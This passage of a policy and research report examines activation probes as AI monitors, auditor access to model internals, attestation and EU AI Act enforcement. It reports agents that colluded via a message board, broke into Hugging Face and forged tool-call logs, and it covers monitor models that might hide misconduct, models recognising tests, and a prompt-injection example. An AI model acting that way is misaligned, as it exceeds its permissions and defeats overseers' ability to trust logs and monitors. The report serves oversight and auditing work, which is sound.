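The 2.7% overhead does not apply to phones. A step of 47 ms is very slow for such a small model. If a faster chip cut that to 5 ms and the probes still took 1.28 ms, they would add about 26%. The laptop's processor also held the activations in its own memory, whereas a phone might have to move them from a specialised chip to wherever the probe runs. Undercurrent relies on PyTorch hooks, which a compiled phone model doesn't have. Phones also slow down when they get hot, which a short test on a laptop can't show.

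It doesn't carry over to larger models either. GPT-2's activations have 768 numbers and Llama-3.2-3B's have 3,072, so the first layer of the same kind of probe would need four times as many multiplications, while the model itself has about 26 times as many parameters. The probes' share of the operations should therefore fall, but the time needed to start a calculation and copy data doesn't shrink in the same way. Khatri reports no test on a phone, so developers would need to measure speed, battery use and accuracy on the actual device.

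Khatri's other experiment shows that one person with a laptop can read a model's activations, find labelled data and fit a probe. On the same laptop, Khatri trained linear probes to detect toxic comments, using 2,000 labelled examples. Each run took about four minutes, and the AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.85, depending on the layer. With one of these probes attached, GPT-2 kept generating text after a friendly remark about a recipe but stopped after one token when the prompt was an insult. Khatri stresses that this is a demonstration, not a usable filter.

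### Who receives the score?

A local monitor works best when it protects the device's owner, who then has no reason to remove it. For example, an agent on someone's laptop might read a web page with a hidden instruction to send the owner's files to a stranger. A probe that recognised the instruction could pause the agent and warn the owner, and nobody else would need to know.

A misuse monitor restricts what the device's owner can do with the model. If it blocks a request for help with a cyberattack, the developer learns of the attempt only if the device reports it. Without such reports, the developer can't connect repeated attempts or warn other companies, as a cloud provider could.

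Reporting of safety problems currently depends largely on people. Apple, for example, asks app developers to report them through its Feedback Assistant. On Android, AICore has no direct internet access, and its requests go through a separate open-source service. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022) explains that features in the Private Compute Core, an isolated part of Android, can use this service to receive model updates and contribute to the training of shared models. Google could perhaps collect counts of monitor alarms the same way, but the published descriptions don't mention this.

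A standard method called randomised response would let Google count alarms without learning which phones had raised them. Each phone tosses a coin. On heads it reports truthfully whether its monitor raised an alarm that day, and on tails it answers yes or no at random. If p is the true share of phones with an alarm, the share that answer yes is

r = p/2 + 1/4

so the company can calculate p = 2r − 1/2, while any single "yes" may be due to chance. With a million phones, the typical error in p is about 0.09 percentage points. That is accurate enough to notice that a new model version has raised the share of phones with alarms from 1% to 2%. But if one phone in 10,000 is used for something dangerous, the error is nearly nine times the number the company is looking for. Private counting can therefore reveal a common fault in a monitor, but not rare misuse.

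An employer that manages its staff's laptops could collect individual scores. Undercurrent can send a probe's results to a server and removes the prompt text by default. Even without the text, an alarm from a self-harm probe reveals something very personal. Undercurrent's documentation discourages covert surveillance and recommends telling people what the monitor looks for.

A device owner who installs an open model can switch off its monitor, as any other host can. The monitor on a built-in model is harder to remove, but the owner can use another model instead. On computers, that model can be large. Apple's engineers describe linking several Mac Studio desktops to run a model with more than a trillion parameters.

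### Can a device prove that its monitor is running?

Hardware attestation lets a device prove to a remote server what software it has loaded. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a protected chip. As the device starts, each program computes a fingerprint of the next one before running it, and the chip records the results. The server then sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprints. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match those of approved software, the server accepts the device. The random number prevents the device from reusing an old answer.

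For the check to cover a monitor, the fingerprints would have to include the model, the runtime, the probe and its threshold. The server would also need something to withhold from devices that fail. For example, the developer of a closed model could encrypt the weights and send the key only to devices that pass.

Attestation proves that a device loaded the right probe, but not that the probe works well. An attacker who exploits a bug after the device has started may be able to alter the running program without changing its recorded fingerprint. An approved phone could also respond to the server's attestation request on behalf of another computer that runs the model without a monitor. To prevent this, the approved software would also have to sign each of the model's answers and its monitor score. Every check requires contact with a server, so the user gives up some of the privacy and offline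 use that are the usual reasons to run a model locally. Apple's and Google's guides to their built-in models don't describe attestation for a safety monitor, so its reliability and cost in this role remain open questions.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot withhold access to it, because the owner already has the weights and can run them on a computer that never contacts the developer's server.

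## What access do outside auditors get, and what would more access buy?

The outside organisations that test the most capable closed models for danger mostly don't read the models' activations, although a hobbyist with a laptop can read every activation of a small open model. The testers send prompts and study the answers, as any customer could. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the governance research institute GovAI, reports that outside evaluations have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release.

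The developer decides which auditors get access, for how long and with which tools. Reviewers have had anything from no time before a release to more than 20 working days. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to let some outsiders work in their offices and see internal records. This gives an auditor far more information, but it does not automatically include access to the model's activations.

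### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

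OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could still describe the general scope and terms of their work. They report that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One of the marked redactions concerns how the main model was trained and used.

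The investigators had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. But OpenAI gave them the agents' raw chains of thought, access to nine researchers and free use of its models, which came to about $400,000.

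The investigators, however, could not prompt the unreleased research model that about 95% of the agents ran on. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. This was a sensible precaution after a break-in, but it ruled out experiments such as changing one line of the instructions to see whether an agent would still join the attack. The investigators also could not regenerate the model's activations to check whether a deception probe would have raised an alarm when the agents began planning to forge their own logs.

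OpenAI could still decrypt the weights for a later team. That team would have to work with incomplete records, because most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

It is hard to say how much activations would have added. The agents often wrote openly about cheating, so the investigators could answer many of their questions from the chains of thought. But the transcripts were often millions of tokens long, and the investigators relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. Sol made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time. About 5% of the attacking agents had also run on Sol, and although the investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, they were not confident that they would have. A probe would have given them evidence that didn't depend on Sol's summaries.

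### Working inside the company

Testing finished models would not have prevented the breach, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. This is a central argument of Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Apollo adds that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it uses a model. Apollo tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend, and it also wants white-box access because a model may behave better when it recognises a test (Apollo Research, 2026).

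Apollo's remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Leaders of several developers committed to hosting such evaluators in September 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company began giving a METR team employee-like access in October and that METR will publish its results. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they examine.

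OpenAI named four organisations in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) with two evaluators' own announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce is a research organisation that builds tools for studying AI behaviour.

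| Evaluator | What it examines | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models work covertly against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sampling from checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records |
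| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | On-site review of those tests |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Goodfire's own platform for analysing internals |

Only Goodfire's entry explicitly includes the model's internals, and its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. METR will be "sampling" checkpoints, which normally means generating text from them. Apollo's access to checkpoints and the computing tools OpenAI promises might allow it to read activations, but the terms do not mention activations. An evaluator who wants to run probes should therefore get activation access in writing and not assume that "employee-like" access includes it.

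Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than he promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but he welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. The publication terms are somewhat better than those of the July investigation. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

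### Is black-box access a minimum or enough?

Two papers in 2024 argued for different amounts of access. Casper and colleagues, in a paper to which Apollo Research contributed, argued that black-box tests cannot support a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and good behaviour on those does not show how the model will behave on the rest. With white-box access, the auditor can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would alter the output, and use them to find a successful attack much faster than by trial and error. Fine-tuning can reveal dangerous knowledge that safety training has only hidden. Studying activations may also show why a model behaved well, which helps predict whether it will continue to.

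Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, concluded that auditors should get at least black-box access, because it lets them test a system while protecting trade secrets and personal data, and apply the same tests to different companies' models. They would grant further access depending on the claim being tested. They compare an audit to a statistical hypothesis test, and to a legal case in which one side must produce enough evidence to meet a standard of proof.

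These positions are compatible, since a minimum level of access may not be enough. In practice, they disagree about who has to justify a request for more. Casper and colleagues treat deeper access as a normal requirement of rigorous work, whereas Cen and Alur's framework would have the auditor explain why a particular question needs it. Much of the case for white-box access depends on auditors using gradients and fine-tuning, so an auditor who only wants to run a probe can ask for much less.

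Few studies directly compare the two kinds of access. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which auditors examined a model with a hidden objective. Auditors who had the weights and the training data found the objective, and a team limited to an API did not. Because the successful auditors had both, the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed. Goyal and colleagues also cite a comparison by Parrack and colleagues in which white-box deception probes performed only slightly better than black-box ones.

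### What can an auditor trade for access?

Cen returned to the question in November 2026 with Goyal and Ho. Their study treats access as one of three resources that an auditor might negotiate for, the others being data and compute. The simulated auditor is a small neural network, called a detector here because at the lowest level of access it reads no activations. Its performance is

P(ℓ, n, p)

where ℓ is the level of access, n the number of queries or transcripts, and p the number of parameters in the detector. Level 0 is the model's output alone, level 1 adds its raw scores or token probabilities, and each further level adds a hidden layer, starting with the one nearest the output. For each combination, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors and recorded how well they did. If two combinations give the same P, the auditor can exchange one resource for another without loss.

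Their fairness audit asks how differently a model treats two groups. If the model gives an average prediction of r₁ for one group and r₀ for the other, the fairness gap is

Δ = |r₁ − r₀|

A lender that approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other has a gap of 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 tiny classifiers with different gaps and had the detector estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. More queries and larger detectors helped a good deal, while access to hidden layers helped very little. This is as expected, because the gap is defined by outputs, so the auditor needs to see enough of them, and activations can't replace them. With simple counting and approval rates near one half, 50 queries per group give a typical error of √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.1. To reduce that to 0.01, the auditor needs 5,000 queries per group.

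In the manipulation audit, the auditor submits an input and a dishonest developer returns the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues made this hard to spot by choosing a similar input on which the model was about equally confident of the opposite answer. A detector given only the yes-or-no prediction scored an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, no matter how much data or compute it had. Averaged over all budgets, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle one almost nothing and the first 0.05. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps details that later layers discard.

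For the lie-detection audit, Goyal and colleagues moved from tiny classifiers to four open-weight language models. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The detector received the question and the reply but not the hidden instruction.

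The detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.92 with activations from one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, slightly better than the 0.90 they averaged with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. With both one layer and 3,000 transcripts, they averaged 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

| Audit | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (average error) | Falls by 0.01–0.03 | Falls by 0.04–0.10, except with small detectors | Falls by 0.02–0.10 |
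| Manipulated answers (AUROC) | Rises by about 0.19 in all | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies (AUROC) | Rises by 0.13 with the first hidden layer | Rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Rises by at most 0.035 |

The averages don't show how much the benefit of more access varied between language models. With only the text of the reply, the detectors reached 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so full access could add at most 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. On Mistral, deeper layers continued to help, and extra data could make up for missing layers. A rule that granted auditors one layer because that was enough for Llama might give them too little for another model.

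The detectors did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. In one, a model denied knowing something after the user revealed a harmful purpose. In another, a model gave a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions. Detectors that used all the layers and all the training data had an average AUROC of 0.99 on familiar lies but 0.67 on new ones. On answers changed under pressure, the Llama and Mistral detectors did no better than chance. When detectors had access to hidden layers, extra training data usually made them worse on new kinds of lie, probably because it fitted them more closely to one kind.

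The experiment probably exaggerates how much activations add, for two reasons. First, the detectors with text access received only a compressed count of the words in the question and the reply, without their order, whereas a language model would have read the text itself. Second, the lies were wrong answers to factual questions, so a text monitor that knew the facts could have caught most of them without access to the model.

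The other problem is that the model was given a hidden instruction to deceive. The detector had no access to the instruction's text, but the model's activations would still carry traces of it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors may have learned to recognise such traces, which would explain why they failed on lies that arose in other ways. An auditor who writes the prompts already knows the instructions, and so gains nothing from a detector that only detects them.

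The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its headline result of 0.92 against 0.90. An auditor with a few labelled examples and access to one hidden layer can build a good detector for a known kind of lie. To find a kind of lie that nobody has yet labelled, the auditor needs more varied examples, which deeper access to the same model will not supply. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and compute together for each type of audit. That would be better than a general promise of "white-box access", which might give an auditor the weights of a very large model but no transcripts and no machine to run it on.

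### How can a developer give access safely?

Companies worry that an auditor, or somebody who hacks an auditor, will steal the model. Hurel and colleagues examined this problem for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, in workshops with evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier developers. Google supported the project. The team's Access–Risk Matrix lists six types of access, from sending queries to working with a model's internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. For each type, it rates the severity of seven risks: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the audit should have ended. The team then matches the risks with controls and assigns each control to the developer, the evaluator or both.

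The grid separates dangers that the term "white-box access" lumps together. An auditor who receives activations from one layer cannot leak the weights, because the auditor never has them. The remaining risks are imitation, loss of privacy and evasion of the monitor. Each of these is smaller if the auditor receives only probe scores. Hurel and colleagues considered private evaluators of closed models and left out government regulators, who may have stronger legal powers and may also be more attractive targets for foreign spies.

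The simplest safeguard is to have auditors work on site, on the company's own computers. The July investigators did this, and OpenAI's plans for embedded evaluators include a secure on-site environment. The model never leaves the company, and the company can inspect what the auditors take with them. But the auditors depend on the company for tools, data and time, and the company can often see what they are testing.

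A developer can give auditors more freedom in an isolated environment, a group of machines that holds the model and has no ordinary internet connection. The auditors can run any program there, including one that reads every layer, but a gate limits how much data they can export. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB at two bytes each, so with a limit of 10 MB a day, smuggling them out would take 14,000 days, or about 38 years. Under the same limit, auditors could export 2.5 million probe scores a day. Exporting activations from one layer for 10,000 prompts would take more than two weeks, so the auditors should train their probes inside the environment.

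Auditors can also work remotely through a tool that runs approved operations and returns limited results. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine the threats to such evaluations and the safeguards that both sides need. The National Deep Inference Fabric already provides such a tool for open models. For a closed model, the developer would also have to limit how many different probes an auditor can submit, because an auditor with the results of thousands of probes can reconstruct the full activations.

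Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need privacy too, for their test sets. An audit run on the developer's own servers protects the model but exposes the test set to the developer.

Special hardware can protect both the developer's weights and the auditor's test prompts. Some processors can encrypt a program's memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The developer and the auditor would first inspect the test program and agree on what it may output. The chip would then sign a fingerprint of the loaded program, as in phone attestation. If the fingerprint matched that of the inspected program, the developer would send it the decryption key for the weights, and the auditor would send it the decryption key for the test prompts. The program would run the model, apply the probe and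 release only the agreed result. Both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected hardware.

Cryptography can replace some of that trust, and a linear probe suits it unusually well because its score is a weighted sum. Certain encryption schemes let anyone add encrypted numbers together, or multiply them by known whole numbers, without decrypting them. Write E(w) for a number w encrypted with the auditor's key. The auditor sends the encrypted probe weights. The developer, which knows the activation x, rounds its entries to whole numbers and computes

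x₁·E(w₁) + x₂·E(w₂) + … = E(x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …)

where the operations on the left are the scheme's own versions of addition and multiplication. Only the auditor can decrypt the answer. The auditor learns the score but not the activation, and the developer learns neither the score nor what the probe detects. This is far slower than ordinary arithmetic, but an audit of a few thousand prompts could tolerate that.

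The developer's model still has to read the test prompts, so encrypting the probe does not hide them. To hide the prompts too, the developer would have to run the whole model on encrypted data, which would be impractically slow for a large model. Encrypting the probe also prevents the developer from checking whether it is a genuine probe or a list of weights designed to extract activations, so the developer would have to rely on a strict limit on the number of probes.

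Auditors can use any of these methods without publishing what they see. Apollo Research suggests that an independent reviewer could examine sensitive internals and report only the conclusion. The public would have to trust the reviewer, which is easier if the reviewer can also disclose what the company refused to show.

### How would an auditor know that the activations are genuine?

A developer could deceive an auditor by supplying activations from a better-behaved model, running the right model on a different prompt, or altering the numbers. Goyal and colleagues' manipulation audit tests a case of running the model on a different input. They argue that access to hidden layers makes deception harder, because keeping many layers of activations consistent with one another is harder than changing a single output. They add that the auditor needs a sufficiently sophisticated detector and many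 samples to notice inconsistencies.

The layers fit together because each one is calculated from the one before. If X₃₁ stands for the activations of all the tokens at layer 31, and F₃₂ for the calculation that the next layer performs, then

X₃₂ = F₃₂(X₃₁)

up to small rounding differences. Anyone who can run that layer can check the equation, so a developer that altered only X₃₂ would be caught. The auditor does not have to check everything. If a share f of the records is false and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

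1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With 1% of the records false, 300 checks give a 95% chance.

Activations from a complete run of another model would pass this test, because they are consistent with one another. To prevent this substitution, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights before the audit. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint. The auditor, or a program on protected hardware, would recompute the fingerprint from the weights in use and run the test prompts on those same weights. An on-site auditor who does this would not need activations from the developer.

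The auditor still has to establish that the fingerprinted checkpoint is the one that serves customers. The auditor could send the same prompts to the checkpoint and the public service and compare the answers. This would expose a crude substitution, but detecting a subtle one would require many answers because language models choose their words partly at random. Token probabilities would make the comparison much easier, but the big providers often withhold them. Protected hardware on the production servers could sign each answer together with the fingerprint of the model that produced it, but the developer would have to install it across its entire service.

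Wijk and colleagues faced a similar problem with transcripts. OpenAI assured them that it had not redacted the transcripts, and they looked for independent confirmation that the set was complete. They picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board, looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor could use the same approach for activations by comparing two records the developer produces separately, such as billing data and monitoring logs.

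The investigators also found a danger unrelated to OpenAI's honesty. In around 7% of the transcripts, agents had forged tool calls, so that the log showed one command while the agent ran another. The forgeries the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Replay might help, because an agent that breaks into the logging system can change the record of its commands but has no comparable way to edit activations that an investigator later computes from the tokens the agent read and wrote. A suitable probe might show that the agent knew a command was fake, although nobody has yet tested one on these transcripts.

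### Checking a monitor is a different job from running one

An auditor with good access doesn't need to operate a developer's monitor to find out whether it works. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) sets out claims about this that an embedded evaluator could test, including three about coverage, capability and trust. The paper covers monitors for agents that a developer uses internally, but the same claims apply to monitors of customer traffic.

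To test coverage, an auditor checks whether the monitor runs everywhere it should by comparing a list of all traffic with a list of the traffic the monitor scored. The auditor doesn't need access to the model's activations to do this. Such a comparison could have revealed the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters that the company disclosed in August 2026.

To test capability, the auditor plants examples of misbehaviour and counts how many the monitor catches. If it catches all n of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below roughly

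3/n

so 60 planted cases support a limit of 5%, and 300 support a limit of 1%. This holds only for misbehaviour that resembles the planted cases. Goyal and colleagues' fall from 0.99 to 0.67 shows how little a good result on one kind of lie may reveal about another. The auditor should therefore plant cases that the developer has not seen, and should have activation access to see whether a missed case left a trace that a better probe could have found.

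The claim about trust arises because developers often build monitors from their own language models. Such a monitor might share the flaws of the agent it watches, or even hide the agent's misconduct, as the July investigators feared Sol might. A linear probe is too simple to collude with the agent, but the model it reads might still learn to avoid triggering it.

Running a monitor requires much more. The operator needs a place in the serving system, the power to act on alarms, and staff who can respond at any hour. An auditor that took this on would soon be assessing its own work, and the developer could blame it for anything the monitor missed. Anthropic insists that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. An outside operator would also raise privacy concerns, because it would process signals from every customer's conversations.

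A more limited arrangement would keep the auditor informed between visits. The developer could run a probe the auditor had fitted and send back only daily totals, such as the number of requests scored and the number above each of several thresholds. The auditor would receive no conversations or activations and could not block anything. GovAI recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. If an update broke a probe the day after one of those reports, the public might not learn of it for three months, but the auditor could notice it in the daily totals the next morning.

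## What do current laws and codes say about access to activations?

The developer of a closed model can refuse almost anyone who asks for its activations. The exception is the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to order access to a model's internals and fine a company that refuses. Its reported steps so far have all been requests for information. The word "activations" never appears in the Commission's rules, but it does appear in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, with a qualification that leaves companies much of the choice. American state laws focus on what companies must disclose, and the British and American testing institutes test models by agreement with developers.

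### What the Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act applies its heaviest duties to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are models with frontier capabilities whose harms could spread across the EU. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Article 55* requires providers (the companies that put these models on the market) to evaluate the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

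The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Under Article 91, it may demand the documents the Act requires a provider to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It could learn a good deal about a monitor without access to the model by asking for the monitor's test results or a record of which traffic it covered.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office may do this to check compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

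Under Article 93, the Commission can request corrective measures, up to withdrawing a model from the market. It can require a provider to mitigate a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so documents alone are not enough. This measure could in principle be a monitor that reads activations, although the article does not specify a technique.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

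### Weights, servers and "system state"

Article 92 names two means of access, APIs and source code, but neither would provide activations. An ordinary API returns text, and source code cannot produce activations without the weights. The Commission filled the gap with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August. Under this regulation, access may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". It may extend to everything the provider's own employees can access.

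Activations are numbers held in a machine's memory while the model responds, so the ordinary meaning of "system state" covers them. Even without that phrase, the Commission could compute the activations for any prompt it chose if it had the weights and suitable hardware.

The right to modify a model's internal state goes beyond what a probe requires. This right would let an evaluator suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether it then behaves worse. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes such experiments by Anthropic on its own models.

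When private auditors work on a developer's servers, the developer can see what they are testing. The regulation also addresses this problem, by letting the Commission require the provider to switch off logging that would record the Commission's access. The Commission may also set minimum speeds, so a provider could not comply by offering an interface too slow to use.

Each decision requesting access must specify the means, components and conditions of access, and the access must suit the aims of the evaluation. A provider could argue that a demand for weights is disproportionate when probe scores would be enough, or that an implementing regulation, which ranks below the Act, cannot extend access to weights when the Act's article does not mention them. The second argument looks weak, since "further appropriate technical means" plainly allows for more than APIs and source code, but no court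 has ruled on it.

Article 92 is also limited to evaluating a model and does not cover supervising its daily traffic. The regulation provides for real-time information sharing through APIs and lets the Commission set the method and duration. The Commission could perhaps use this to receive a monitor's daily totals during an investigation, but neither text establishes a permanent feed.

The Commission may have difficulty finding independent experts to do the work. When it judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contract the expert had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but the four groups in OpenAI's embedded pilot, which have some of the most experience with the internals of closed models, may have trouble qualifying. The Commission can also directly appoint members of the scientific panel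 to do the work.

### How the Commission has used its powers

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

After the summer's security incidents, the AI Office asked OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic about a model that got into three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Office had already found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use.

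In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could begin that month.

If the replies under Article 91 are not enough for the Commission to judge compliance, it can carry out an evaluation under Article 92, which could affect access to the models.

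The attack on Hugging Face could test the limits of that power. Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. A likely difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If that exclusion covers the unreleased research model that most of the attacking agents ran on, the Commission may have no right to its activations. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development, and this requirement would have little effect if the Act did not apply before release.

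The Commission also needs staff who can use the access it obtains. It has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser for model testing, according to its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

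### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Three of its passages concern access for evaluators:

| Passage | Activations | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 3.4, on evaluation teams | Named, "as appropriate" | Gradients, raw token scores, chains of thought, versions with the fewest safeguards; 20 business days as a typical period |
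| Appendix 3.5, on independent external evaluators | Only through a reference to Appendix 3.4 | The company may not store or analyse their tests without permission |
| Measure 3.5, on outside evaluators once a model is on the market | Not mentioned | Free access to the most capable version, its chains of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards |

Under Appendix 3.4, teams are to get adequate access, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". Under Appendix 3.5, external evaluators are to get "adequate access, information, time, and other resources (pursuant to Appendix 3.4)". Readers disagree about whether this reference extends the whole Appendix 3.4 list to external evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists activations among the things external evaluators should get. Apollo Research, itself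 an external evaluator, describes the list as applying to in-house teams.

The wording gives some support to each side. Appendix 3.4 refers to evaluation teams without limiting them to employees, and it sets out when a company may rely on an external evaluator's assurances about staffing. The Code's glossary also defines "including" as introducing the minimum a term requires. However, the rules on reporting to the AI Office link Appendix 3.4 to internal teams and Appendix 3.5 to external ones.

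The Future of Life Institute's reading is better, because a reference to Appendix 3.4 would have little purpose if the appendix's list did not apply. But the practical difference is small, since "as appropriate" qualifies the list for everyone. An external evaluator can use the Code to argue for access to activations but can't insist on it. The evaluator is not a party to the Code, so it would have to persuade the company or hope the Commission took up the matter.

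The argument for giving outside evaluators access to activations is strongest in tests for deception. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, in which internal readings showed unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned being tested in 0.8%. A company whose own team uses such readings would struggle to explain why they are inappropriate for outside evaluators who test for the same thing. The company must also report to the AI Office what access each group received, and the Office can compare the two.

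Charnock and colleagues try to define "appropriate" access more precisely. They match the Code's three categories (best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods) with black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively. Their grey-box level includes activations, so a state-of-the-art evaluation would normally include access to them. This is their own interpretation, and in May 2026 Apollo Research was still asking for official guidelines on the point.

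Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, although the Code gives 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The Commission had no enforcement powers yet. The Code also allows a company to go without external evaluators if its model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified.

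The Code does not require a company to run an internal-state monitor. Its examples of safeguards include monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs. Its examples of monitoring after release include aspects of a model that outsiders cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought. Activations would fit that description equally well. Companies must also tell the AI Office about changes that affect whether their safeguards work, such as a model's chain of thought becoming harder for people to read. The Commission's November question about monitoring concerns the same problem.

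### Who has signed, and what that changes

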